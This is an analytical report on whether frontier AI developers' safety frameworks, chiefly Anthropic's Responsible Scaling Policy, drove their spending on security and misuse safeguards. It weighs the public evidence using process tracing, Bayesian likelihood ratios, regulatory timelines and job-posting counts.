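# Public evidence on whether safety policies drive security and safeguard spending at frontier AI developers

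## What developers claim their safety policies achieved

A safety framework is a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities an AI developer will watch for in its models, and which protections it intends to have in place once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). These policies were voluntary at first, but California, New York and the European Union have since started to require frontier developers to publish similar documents.

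Anthropic claims that its safety policy led it to build stronger protections, though it is hard to establish whether a published framework changes anything inside a company. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), the employee who led the rewriting of the policy, goes further and names a result that he thinks the company would not have reached without the policy. If they are right, the policy redirected staff and effort inside a fast-growing business even though nobody outside the company could enforce it.

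### How a framework works

Under these policies, a developer whose model passes some capability threshold should have a stated set of protections in place. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns a model that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic grouped the matching protections into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under ASL-2, the baseline, it trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and defended their weights against opportunistic theft. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.) ASL-3 called for protection against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to fill in the detail once it better understood what such models could do.

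A model also falls under the stricter level if the developer cannot show that it is well below the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 for this reason, without having determined that the model needed them.

The "then" part of Anthropic's if-then commitment has weakened over time. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from a more demanding list of measures that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals on which the company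 grades its own progress. The roadmap remains in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026. When Anthropic credits its policy with past successes, it is therefore mostly referring to earlier versions, which made a stronger commitment.

### Security and safeguards

Security protects the developer's own systems, especially the model weights, from thieves, intruders and disloyal staff. Safeguards limit the harm people can do with a model through the developer's own products. Safeguards depend on security because they no longer apply once a thief runs a stolen copy of the model on other hardware. Anthropic has used the word "safeguards" for both. The plans from October 2024 that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page have two headings, "Deployment Safeguards" and "Security Safeguards", so "safeguards" in a quote from the company could mean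 either.

Egress bandwidth controls cap how fast data can leave the protected network where a model's weights are stored. Because weight files are very large, a low cap makes them slow to steal, which gives defenders more time to notice the unusual traffic and block it. For example, a hypothetical one-terabyte file would take about 17 minutes to copy out at one gigabyte per second, but about 28 hours at ten megabytes per second. In May 2025, Anthropic described its controls as preliminary and said it hoped to lower the limits until even an attacker who had already broken in would struggle to finish copying the weights before somebody noticed.

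The egress limits were one of more than 100 security controls. Anthropic itself describes many of the others, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights, as things that security-conscious organisations already do. A company with no framework would have had ordinary reasons to adopt most of the others, so the egress limits are more useful for judging what the framework added.

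The matching example for safeguards is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden. They check user inputs and model outputs in real time and block a narrow class of material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. They still sometimes block legitimate questions, and they make the model more expensive to run. Their main target is the universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block, and a universal one works repeatedly, so an attacker could use it to extract a long chain of working instructions. The classifiers are not meant to withhold single, commonly available facts.

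### Anthropic's claim

In the February 2026 announcement, Anthropic said it had hoped that other companies would follow its example, that the policy's thresholds would help build agreement about the risks, and that governments would be ready to coordinate by the time the hardest protections were required. It had also wanted the policy to be "an internal forcing function", meaning a public target that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone or skip. Anthropic reasoned that if it could not launch a model without the protections, a large and growing staff would understand that they mattered and would build them faster.

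Anthropic concluded that its safety policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards". For example, it says it developed classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 deployment standard. It also says that ASL-3 as a whole was feasible at a reasonable cost to the company.

This claim is narrower than it may look. Anthropic may mean "safeguards" to include security, given how it uses the word, but its only worked example concerns misuse. Showing that a company could feasibly meet a standard also doesn't show that the standard caused the work, since the company might have done most of it anyway. In the announcement, Anthropic gives no figures for money, staff or months gained, and doesn't say what "stronger" is compared with. It also admits to disappointments, chiefly that the thresholds turned out too ambiguous to persuade anyone else and that governments moved slowly. Those admissions deserve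 some credit, but they are also the reasons it gives for the rewrite it was announcing, just as the success with forcing functions is its reason for the new roadmap.

### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky's post makes the claim much more specific, so that it could be proved wrong. He writes for himself, not for Anthropic. He worked on the original idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and moved to Anthropic full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main job. He is therefore well placed to know what the policy achieved, but he also has a stake in the answer.

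Karnofsky is most confident about the policy's effect on jailbreaks. For the uses that the extra-strong classifiers target, he believes Anthropic reached a resistance to jailbreaks that it would not have reached without "something very much like the RSP" (its Responsible Scaling Policy). Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to do so. He thinks much of the policy's effect also came from getting the more routine work done. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into production systems, keep them cheap and fast, and refit them as they changed. Somebody had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide who deserved an exemption. Partner companies that serve Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. These tasks fell to people with different managers and priorities, and Karnofsky thinks that without a shared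 goal, only some would have cared and the result would have been weak.

Karnofsky is "pretty uncertain" whether the result was worth the energy it took, and he grants that the researchers might have done something better with the time. He also notes that companies complete plenty of cross-departmental projects without a safety policy, but he considers this an odd goal for a business and has the strong impression that the policy explains why it ranked so high. A commenter under his post doubts that the work achieved much, guessing that roughly ten hours of effort will jailbreak basically any model, which would barely slow down a serious weapons project. The commenter admits to having spent perhaps five hours thinking about it. Even if the commenter is right, the policy could still have driven a large effort that produced little protection.

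**Security.** Karnofsky reports a mixture of success and failure. He says the policy "galvanized a concerted effort" to reach ASL-3 security, which in practice meant concentrating on a few measures, especially egress bandwidth controls. He thinks it was good that the policy led to more aggressive building of security capacity. He is less sure about two other effects he attributes to it, a stronger focus on the model weights and more work on egress limits. The egress limits seem to him a reasonable bet, but he worries that the attention to weights may have drawn effort away from "unsexy" security work, the many small improvements that make a company harder to attack in general. If so, the policy increased the total effort but also misdirected part of it, which an outsider who measured only the total would miss.

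Anthropic staff disagreed about what ASL-3 required. Some thought it meant that a skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic for the time available. Others thought it did not cover sophisticated insiders, and he believes the company would probably meet that weaker requirement without any egress limits. Anthropic settled the wording on May 14, 2025 by amending a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the standard, according to the policy's version history. It activated ASL-3 the same month. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been. Still, an approaching requirement can lead a company to narrow that requirement as well as work to meet it, and the fact that Anthropic "met ASL-3" does not show how much each contributed.

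Karnofsky found that the higher levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, created little useful pressure and did some harm. Staff generally understood these levels to require protecting model weights against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability that models would need such protection within about two years. He sees no plausible way to provide it in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something with much the same effect. Anthropic's announcement makes a similar point, citing a report in which RAND, a research institute, describes its own top security level as "currently not possible". Karnofsky writes that, given such a goal, people lost the urgency they had shown in working toward ASL-3. They could gamble on long shots, or make incremental improvements and hope the requirement never took effect.

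Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to slow down or stop unilaterally, so there was, in his words, "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed it. He felt that pressure himself, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. He concludes that a forcing function works best when its goal is ambitious and achievable, and that the goal must also be worth reaching, or a company will put a lot of effort into the wrong thing.

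### Why a public goal would have any effect

Karnofsky believes most of the old policy's force came from everyone at the company knowing that a goal was public and had leadership behind it. In his account, anyone who endangered the goal, by acting or by failing to act, ran into friction and perhaps a complaint to management. Missing the goal would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and show up in performance reviews. He doubts that the policy worked through its threat to block new models if protections were not in place, and he does not think it ever made people sacrifice all their other objectives to the safety goals.

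He gives a small example. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it wrote a report explaining why it believed its protections met the standard. Since then, when somebody has proposed loosening a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues have often pointed out that the company will have to explain the change in the report's next update. Nobody forbids the change, but having to explain it is now a reason not to make it.

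If this is how it works, the if-then structure may matter less than the publicity and the backing from the top. The Frontier Safety Roadmap relies on this assumption, since it drops the if-then threat and keeps the public goals. It would also be harder to credit the framework with the effect, because determined leaders can create friction without publishing anything. Anthropic has acknowledged this in one case. In May 2026 it decided against setting a new dated goal for how long it keeps customer data for safety purposes, explaining in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions".

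### Other developers, and the trouble with taking anyone's word

The claims above are all about Anthropic. Anthropic also says that some other developers have put in bioweapon-related classifiers similar to its own, and it credits its policy with encouraging them to adopt frameworks. This is Anthropic's own account of its influence, and it does not show whether a framework changed what OpenAI or Google DeepMind then spent, since a developer can easily write a policy around protections it had already decided to build. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI claimed that its framework drove its spending, that claim would need the same scrutiny as Anthropic's.

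The claim is hard to scrutinize because it compares Anthropic with a hypothetical Anthropic that never adopted the policy. Karnofsky was in the meetings, but outsiders can't see the security budget, the disputes over how engineers were assigned, or any plans that predated the policy. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes of its progress in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Outsiders can see public signs of spending, such as job advertisements, security certificates, bounties for jailbreaks, disclosed breaches and model release dates. This evidence doesn't show why the money was spent. But if the policy changed what Anthropic built and whom it hired, some of these signs should appear earlier, or in different places, than they would have through ordinary commercial growth.

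## How to turn the claim into something evidence can test

Anthropic's statement that its policy led to stronger protections contains three claims: investment in security or safeguards rose, the increase went to things the policy requires, and investment would not have risen as much or as soon if the company had never adopted such a policy. The first claim can be true without the other two, so each needs its own evidence.

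Most public evidence bears only on the first claim. For example, a job advertisement shows that a company wants to hire a security engineer. Its wording may hint at what the engineer will protect, which helps a little in testing the second claim, but it almost never shows whether the company would have advertised the job without its safety policy. Headcounts, certificates and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws) have much the same weakness.

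Testing the second claim means comparing the spending with the framework's wording. Anthropic made this easier in October 2024, seven months before it activated ASL-3, by publishing a non-binding list of the controls it planned. Some are controls any bank might use, such as patching laptops promptly and keeping an inventory of software. Others make sense mainly for a company with model weights to protect, such as planting fake weights on its network as bait for intruders.

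The third claim depends on what Anthropic would have done if it had never written a policy, which no evidence can show directly. "As much" and "as soon" also describe different effects. A framework might lead the company to build a protection it would never have built otherwise, or to build one a few months earlier than it would have anyway. The second effect is easier to believe but less valuable, though a few months could still matter if a dangerous model came out during them.

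### What else could have caused the spending

A rival explanation is another cause that would produce the same evidence. Five are obvious: the company grew, its business customers demanded security, it feared theft by states or competitors, it reacted to an incident, or the law required the spending. The table compares their differing predictions with the framework's.

| Explanation | When investment rises | What the money buys | Where else it should appear |
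|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | After adoption, faster as a model nears a threshold | Measures the framework calls for, even unprofitable ones | Mainly at developers with similar commitments |
| Company growth | In step with revenue and total staff | A bit more of everything | Any fast-growing technology company |
| Business customers | Around large sales to companies and governments | Certificates, audits, protection of customer data | Ordinary cloud and software companies |
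| Fear of theft | As the models become more valuable | Protection of weights and research secrets | Any developer with secret weights |
| An incident | Abruptly, in the weeks or months afterwards | A fix for the weakness involved | The affected company and its close peers |
| Law | In the run-up to a legal deadline | Whatever the law lists, plus paperwork | Every developer the law covers |

These causes can all affect the same team. Anthropic's October 2024 list included a planned executive council to check whether the security programme met its obligations under industry practices, contracts, internal policies and regulations. A security engineer who joined that programme was probably working to meet all four kinds of obligation.

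The rival explanations are stronger for security than for safeguards. A company afraid of spies would guard its weights with or without a policy, but fear of theft doesn't explain classifiers that stop customers from getting help with nerve agents. Customer demand is also a weak explanation for those classifiers, since they sometimes block harmless questions from paying customers. The case for the framework therefore starts out stronger for safeguards, which is also where Karnofsky is most confident.

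A sixth possibility, which is harder to rule out, is that leaders' worry about catastrophic misuse may lead them both to write a policy and to pay for protections, with the policy itself adding little. This explanation predicts nearly everything in the framework's row of the table. The best chance to tell the two explanations apart is when the policy changes but the leaders stay. If a company drops a requirement and the work it called for continues at the same pace, the requirement probably had little effect.

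### What the law requires, and from when

California's Senate Bill 53 became law on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that took in more than $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Each must publish a framework and comply with it. The statute, which an online archive of AI laws reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists what the framework has to describe. The list includes thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, the mitigations that follow from them, and the practices that protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". A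 developer must review its framework every year, and must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. (Separate parts of the law deal with incident reports and whistleblowers.)

SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a company with modest practices could comply by describing them honestly. Lawmakers also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis, and $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company with these duties. Bad publicity might worry a developer more than the fine, but SB 53 alone does not seem to be a good explanation for a large security budget.

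Since January 2026, a large developer that breaks its framework may also be breaking the law, which makes the framework's own effect harder to isolate. When a developer builds a control that its framework requires, outsiders can't tell whether it did so because of the framework or the law. The frameworks also influenced the law. The legislature noted in the bill's findings that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, and Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expects it to be much easier for regulation to require what developers already do. Some spending that looks like legal compliance may therefore be an indirect effect of the early frameworks, though one that differs from the internal pressure that Anthropic describes.

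The European rules are far more detailed. The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced ones. The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). For companies that sign, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code.

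The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, hosts a copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers much of this subject. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework and to a security goal that names the attackers they mean to stop, including insiders. They agree to encrypt unreleased weights, keep a register of every device that stores them, check the backgrounds of staff who might reach them, and harden the interfaces that lead to them, for instance by limiting the rate of output. Where appropriate, they also commission outside security reviews and run bug bounties. They may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. Safeguards, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs, must hold up against jailbreaking. Management has to oversee the allocation of staff and money for all this. A company that hired security engineers,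 paid bug bounties and installed classifiers in 2026 could therefore have been following the Code.

The final Code appeared on July 10, 2025. The duties applied to new models from August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement was due to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market, enforcement begins in August 2027, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a Commission notice reprinted by Portugal's trade agency, AICEP.

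Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, before any of these duties applied, so the law is a fairly weak alternative explanation for the protections it had in place by then. But companies prepare for laws they expect. Drafting the Code took nine months, and *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared its third draft with what leading developers already did voluntarily. California's governor had vetoed an earlier bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in 2024. The law is therefore a possible contributor from 2024, a strong one from July 2025, and often a sufficient explanation from August 2026.

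The same dates put a rough limit on the "as soon" part of the claim. If the Code would have pushed Anthropic to install its weapons classifiers by August 2026 even without a policy of its own, the policy brought them forward by about fifteen months at most. Karnofsky may be claiming more than this, since he thinks the company reached a level of protection it would otherwise have missed, and the Code doesn't specify how robust the safeguards must be.

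METR (2025) labels the elements of a framework by whether they derive from the Code, from SB 53, or directly from neither, which is a starting point for finding commitments that the law does not explain. The Code could still explain some commitments in the last group, because it commits signatories to the state of the art, which includes good practices it does not name.

### Four ways to separate the causes

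Timing is the easiest thing to check. Anthropic's version history lists the first policy on September 19, 2023, version 2.0 on October 15, 2024 and version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. If the policy drove effort, that effort should increase sharply as a model approaches a threshold, whereas growth alone would produce a smoother rise. Revenue and the value of the models were also rising over those years, which makes the two explanations harder to separate. A company can also write its existing practices into a policy. Anthropic noted in October 2024 that "many of these security measures are already in place". A control that predates the commitment counts against the claim, unless an earlier version of the policy prompted it.

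A close match between the policy's wording and the eventual measure makes coincidence less likely. In October 2024 Anthropic planned classifiers that would check prompts and answers in real time, and in May 2025 it activated classifiers that fit that description well. The egress limits are a weaker match. Karnofsky links them to the policy more closely than any other security measure, yet they appear under none of the list's seventeen security headings. Anthropic may have planned them without disclosing them, since it described its controls only in general terms, or it may have thought of them later. They suit the policy's purpose, but an outsider cannot trace them to a specific line in the published plan.

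Comparison with developers that lack the policy would be more convincing still, but there are no good ones to compare with. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and since January 2026 California has required one from every large developer. The remaining differences are in the wording of the policies and the developers' legal positions. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole EU Code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories, though it still has to satisfy the AI Act some other way. Copying between developers can also hide a policy's effect. If a rival copies Anthropic's classifiers, Anthropic's policy will seem unnecessary for building them, even though it may have prompted both developers' classifiers. For security, a developer that publishes its weights makes a poor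 comparison because it no longer has secret weights to protect, and the Code lifts the security commitment in that case.

A measure's cost also helps distinguish between explanations for it. Growth and customer demand are good explanations for measures that pay for themselves, such as a certificate that wins contracts, but poor ones for a classifier that makes the model more expensive to run and blocks harmless questions. Expensive safeguards can still improve a developer's reputation or please a regulator, though, and leaders with strong convictions may pay for them without any policy. A costly measure therefore makes the commercial explanations less plausible but leaves the others about as plausible as before.

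### Hoops and smoking guns

Political scientists have a similar problem when they try to explain a single war or reform, which they can't rerun with one cause removed. Many use process tracing, which means searching within the case for evidence that one explanation predicts and its rivals don't. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts this evidence into four tests. Failing a hoop test eliminates an explanation, but passing doesn't confirm it. Passing a smoking-gun test confirms an explanation, while failing only weakens it somewhat. A straw-in-the-wind test slightly strengthens or weakens an explanation. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest, but such tests are rare in practice.

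A fair hoop test for Anthropic is whether the company still had work to do on its ASL-3 protections after it committed to them in September 2023. If it had already finished them, the claim would fail. It was still building its classifiers in October 2024, so the claim passes, but so do most rival explanations. A smoking gun would be a planning memo in which managers moved engineers from a product to the classifiers and gave the ASL-3 standard as the reason. Outsiders have no such memo, but this is only weak evidence against the claim because companies seldom publish them.

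Collier warns against taking the labels rigidly, since the same fact can be a straw in the wind or a smoking gun depending on what else the investigator knows. In a 2019 note he adds that rival explanations don't always exclude one another. That is true here, since a framework and a big customer might both lead a developer to adopt the same control. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, handle the overlap by rewriting such causes as graded alternatives. For security spending these could be "mostly the framework", "both about equally" and "mostly customers", only one of which can be true. They would drop Collier's four labels, because the strength of evidence is a matter of degree.

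### Weighing a single trace

Fairfield and Charman measure that strength with Bayes' rule, which for two competing explanations comes to:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are how strongly someone favours the claim before looking at the trace, and the posterior odds are how strongly they should favour it afterwards. Odds of 1 to 1 equal a probability of 50%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the trace if the framework drove the investment, divided by the probability of seeing it if something else did.

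The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer doubles its security team. If its framework drove the investment, the probability of this might be 0.9. But a fast-growing company with nervous customers would probably have done the same, so the probability under rival explanations might be 0.8. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, which moves even odds only to 53%. Now suppose the developer installs an unusual control that its policy names and that few other companies have. Many developers with such a policy might never install the control, so the probability is only 0.5 if the claim is true, but it is 0.1 under the rival explanations. The ratio is 5, which moves even odds to 83%.

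If the claim is true, the doubled team was more likely than the unusual control, but it barely supports the claim because it was almost as likely under the rival explanations. A team that failed to double would have been more informative. With the same figures, it would have cut the claim's probability from 50% to 33%, so headcount works like a weak hoop test. The unusual control is closer to a smoking gun, since finding it adds 33 percentage points and not finding it subtracts 14.

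"Something else" is too vague to have a probability, so Fairfield and Charman insist on naming each rival explanation separately. In their example, a suspect's glove at a murder scene is strong evidence of guilt if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. The strength of egress limits as evidence also depends on the rival. Business customers would hardly ever ask for them, so their probability under customer demand might be 0.05, for a ratio of 10 if their probability under the framework is 0.5. A company very afraid of spies might well install them unprompted, with a probability of perhaps 0.4, which lowers the ratio to 1.25. The limits are therefore good evidence for the framework over customer demand, but barely evidence for it over fear of theft.

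Fairfield and Charman treat statements similarly. They weigh the fact that a particular source made the statement, since the source may have reasons to make it whether or not it is true. Anthropic announced that its policy had worked while introducing a new version of it. The company would probably have said something good about the old version in any case, so the announcement's likelihood ratio should be not far above 1.

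### Are the probabilities just guesses?

Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that these probabilities are subjective judgments. Physicists can often derive such probabilities from a theory and a description of their instruments, but nobody has a theory of how often frightened companies limit their bandwidth. Putting numbers on vague judgments, they write, "may simply disguise that ambiguity with false precision". They don't think ranges solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the endpoints. They also found that a day or two of training was not enough for people to use the method well.

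The usual reply is that people make these guesses anyway. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, reports a remark by the political scientist Macartan Humphreys that Bayesian analysis exposes judgments people already had to make to say what caused what. Anyone who reads a hiring spree as proof that a safety policy works has assumed that the spree would have been unlikely without the policy. Writing that probability down makes the assumption easy to challenge.

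Ranges of probabilities can still show which evidence is worth investigating, even when they are too wide to give a precise answer. Suppose the doubled team had a probability of 0.8 to 0.95 under the claim and 0.7 to 0.9 under the rivals. Starting from even odds, the claim's probability would then be between 47% and 58%. The trace might count slightly for or slightly against the claim, so it is sensible to ignore it. If the unusual control had a probability of 0.3 to 0.7 under the claim and 0.05 to 0.2 under the rivals, the claim's probability would be between 60% and 93%. That range is far too wide to quote as a finding, but the control supports the claim more strongly than the doubled team does at every point in both ranges, so an investigator knows to spend time on the control. The result also depends on the starting probability. A sceptic who gave the claim a 20% chance would go to 56%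 on seeing the control, using the original ratio of 5, but only to 22% on hearing about the team.

Fairfield and Charman cite the statistician I. J. Good, who thought that people cannot reliably judge a shift smaller than the one from even odds to about 5 to 4 (a ratio of 1.25). The doubled team's ratio is 1.125, so by Good's standard the calculated move from 50% to 53% is too small for anyone to judge reliably.

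Fairfield and Charman think the numbers are more useful when two people disagree. If one reader thinks an unusual control almost proves the framework's influence and another is unconvinced, they may well agree on the 0.5 and differ over the 0.1, the share of companies without such a policy that would have built the same control. They can then look for such companies.

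## Job postings

AI developers publish hundreds of job advertisements, which outsiders can date and use to check whether demand for security and safeguards staff rose around the time of a policy. The advertisements also describe the work, and a description of what the new employee will protect is often better evidence than the number of advertisements.

### How to count them

Most job advertisements disappear from a developer's careers page once the company fills the job, so researchers can start by saving the full text of every current one. For earlier dates, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine has copies of many web pages, but its coverage is patchy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind list their jobs on outside recruitment sites, which need a separate search. Choosing the sample dates in advance, for example the first available copy in each quarter, prevents anyone from picking dates that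 favour one answer. For Anthropic, the dates should run from before the first policy in September 2023 to well after the February 2026 rewrite, with extra copies around the October 2024 revision and the activation of ASL-3 in May 2025.

A count of job postings should exclude duplicates, because companies often list one job under several cities or take an advertisement down and repost it. Reference numbers identify some duplicates, but copies on other job sites usually lack them. For example, refresh.cv has an Anthropic advertisement for an insider-risk specialist with at least eight years' experience, and a nearly identical one that asks for five to eight years. Anthropic may have lowered its requirements and reposted the job, or it may have wanted two people. Where the text doesn't show which, the count should be a range that covers both possibilities.

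The next step is to sort the advertisements into security, safeguards, general compliance and everything else. General compliance covers work that any company of that size needs, such as privacy law and financial audits. Sales and most research belong in the last group. Someone has to read the advertisements to do this properly. CSET's *U.S. Demand for Talent at the Intersection of AI and Cybersecurity*, a study from a Georgetown University centre, searched for jobs that listed skills such as network security or firewall software. Many of the results were clearly unrelated to cybersecurity, though excluding five career areas removed most of these. At an AI developer, a search for "security" would also return sales jobs that involve national security agencies.

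The last step is to compare the number of security postings, and their share of all postings, before and after each policy date. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer advertises 30 security roles out of 300 in one year and 90 out of 900 two years later. The count has tripled, but the share is still 10%, so overall hiring growth alone would explain the increase. If the developer had instead advertised 180 security roles out of 900, the share would have doubled to 20%, and hiring growth alone would not explain the increase.

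Even the share of advertisements that are for security jobs can mislead, because jobs that are hard to fill stay on the page longer. If a company posts ten security jobs and ten sales jobs every month, but takes four months to fill a security job and two to fill a sales job, its page will list about 40 security jobs and 20 sales jobs. Qualified security staff are scarce, so this probably inflates security's share at AI developers. Counting new advertisements each month avoids the problem, if the archive has enough copies of the page to show when each job first appeared.

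Changes in a developer's job postings may reflect the wider market. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26.4% as AI Roles Grow* (Curry, 2026) reports that US cybersecurity postings fell 26.4% through September 2026. *AI skills in cybersecurity job postings doubled as junior hiring stalls* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that demand for cybersecurity staff across the G7 countries grew 9.5% in the six months to March compared with a year earlier. These figures cover different periods and countries, so they may both be right, and a comparison would need figures that match the developer's location and dates. For safeguards, *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site, reports that LinkedIn's chief executive said vacancies related to AI safety rose 91% in twelve months. A developer that nearly doubled its safeguards postings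 over that year would therefore only have kept pace with the market.

### What the wording adds

A job posting for a "security engineer" fits every explanation for the spending about equally well. A posting for an engineer to "meet the ASL-3 standard for egress controls" would be much harder to explain without the safety policy, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because a manager who wanted the engineer anyway might cite the policy to get the job approved. A posting that mentions protecting model weights is weaker evidence for the policy's influence, since fear of theft would produce it too, though it is some evidence against customer demand as the explanation.

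Postings for weapons specialists are better evidence about safeguards. *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* (Konrad, 2026) reported that in January 2026 Anthropic was looking for a "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives", preferably with a doctorate in chemistry or a similar field. Ordinary software companies don't need such a specialist. The job also resembles what Anthropic's policy calls for, since one of the policy's thresholds concerns chemical and biological weapons.

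Axios' *Help wanted* found 32 openings at Anthropic in July 2026 for people to stop misuse of its models. They included analyst jobs covering chemicals and explosives, nuclear weapons, cybercrime and financial scams, and most paid in the mid-to-upper $200,000s. One advertisement was for an "Enforcement Analyst focused on Radiological & Nuclear Harms". OpenAI offered a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher in biological and chemical risks.

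The 32 openings are good evidence that Anthropic was spending money on safeguards, but only modest evidence that its policy was the reason. Axios gives no earlier count to compare them with. Regulation is another possible reason, since by July 2026 California's law was in force and the European duties had applied to new models for almost a year. Financial scams also differ greatly from the catastrophes the policy addresses, so at least some of these jobs must have another cause. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to test its systems and strengthen its defences before a model's release, and that naming the exact harm in a job title helps attract the right candidates. This is a sensible reason to write specific advertisements, and it would apply even if the company had no safety policy.

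OpenAI's advertisements come closest to naming a framework. Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists* reports that OpenAI was recruiting researchers and a threat modeller for its Preparedness team, which shares its name with the company's Preparedness Framework. The shared name links the jobs to the policy, though it doesn't show that OpenAI would have had no such team otherwise. None of the passages that Konrad, Axios or Digital Watch reported names a specific level such as ASL-3. If the full archived text is available, it would be worth searching for level names first, because a handful of matches from late 2024 would be stronger evidence than any of the counts below.

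### What the published counts show

The most detailed count of these companies' job postings is *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI. It uses data collected in early March 2026 to group open roles by function at the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Over the previous year, the share of roles in sales and related work had grown from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

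Denain and Hutcheson give no trend for security or safeguards roles, so their study neither supports nor undermines the claim that safety policies drive this spending. But it does show how shares of job postings can mislead. Sales grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's postings, so all other roles fell from 83% to 69%. If security started at 10% of all postings and its share of non-sales postings stayed the same, it would fall to about 8.3% of the total, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that the company had lost interest in security. Calculating security's share of non-sales postings as well would help avoid this mistake.

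Counts by different people can't simply be joined into a series. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* is a newsletter writer's analysis of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that seems to date from a few months before Epoch's. It put sales at roughly 40% of roles at both Anthropic and OpenAI. It also found hardware and chip openings only at Google DeepMind, whereas Epoch found 21 chip-related openings at OpenAI. Hiring may have changed in between, but the two analyses probably also defined their categories differently. The newsletter groups AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering into a single category, so its counts can't be used to separate safeguards from security. The writer examined the roles in that category and concluded that OpenAI's safety hiring was really traditional security.

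80,000 Hours, a careers charity, lists jobs it thinks could reduce the risks from AI. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, which it published in early 2025, reported that its monthly average rose from 63 such jobs in 2023 to 105 in 2024, across all kinds of employer. Over the previous year, it had seen fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI and more at Google DeepMind. Both companies had safety frameworks for most or all of that time, so if the trends are real, having a framework was not enough to keep such hiring growing. This is weak evidence because 80,000 Hours gives no numbers for either company, chooses which jobs to list, and says it has become better at finding them.

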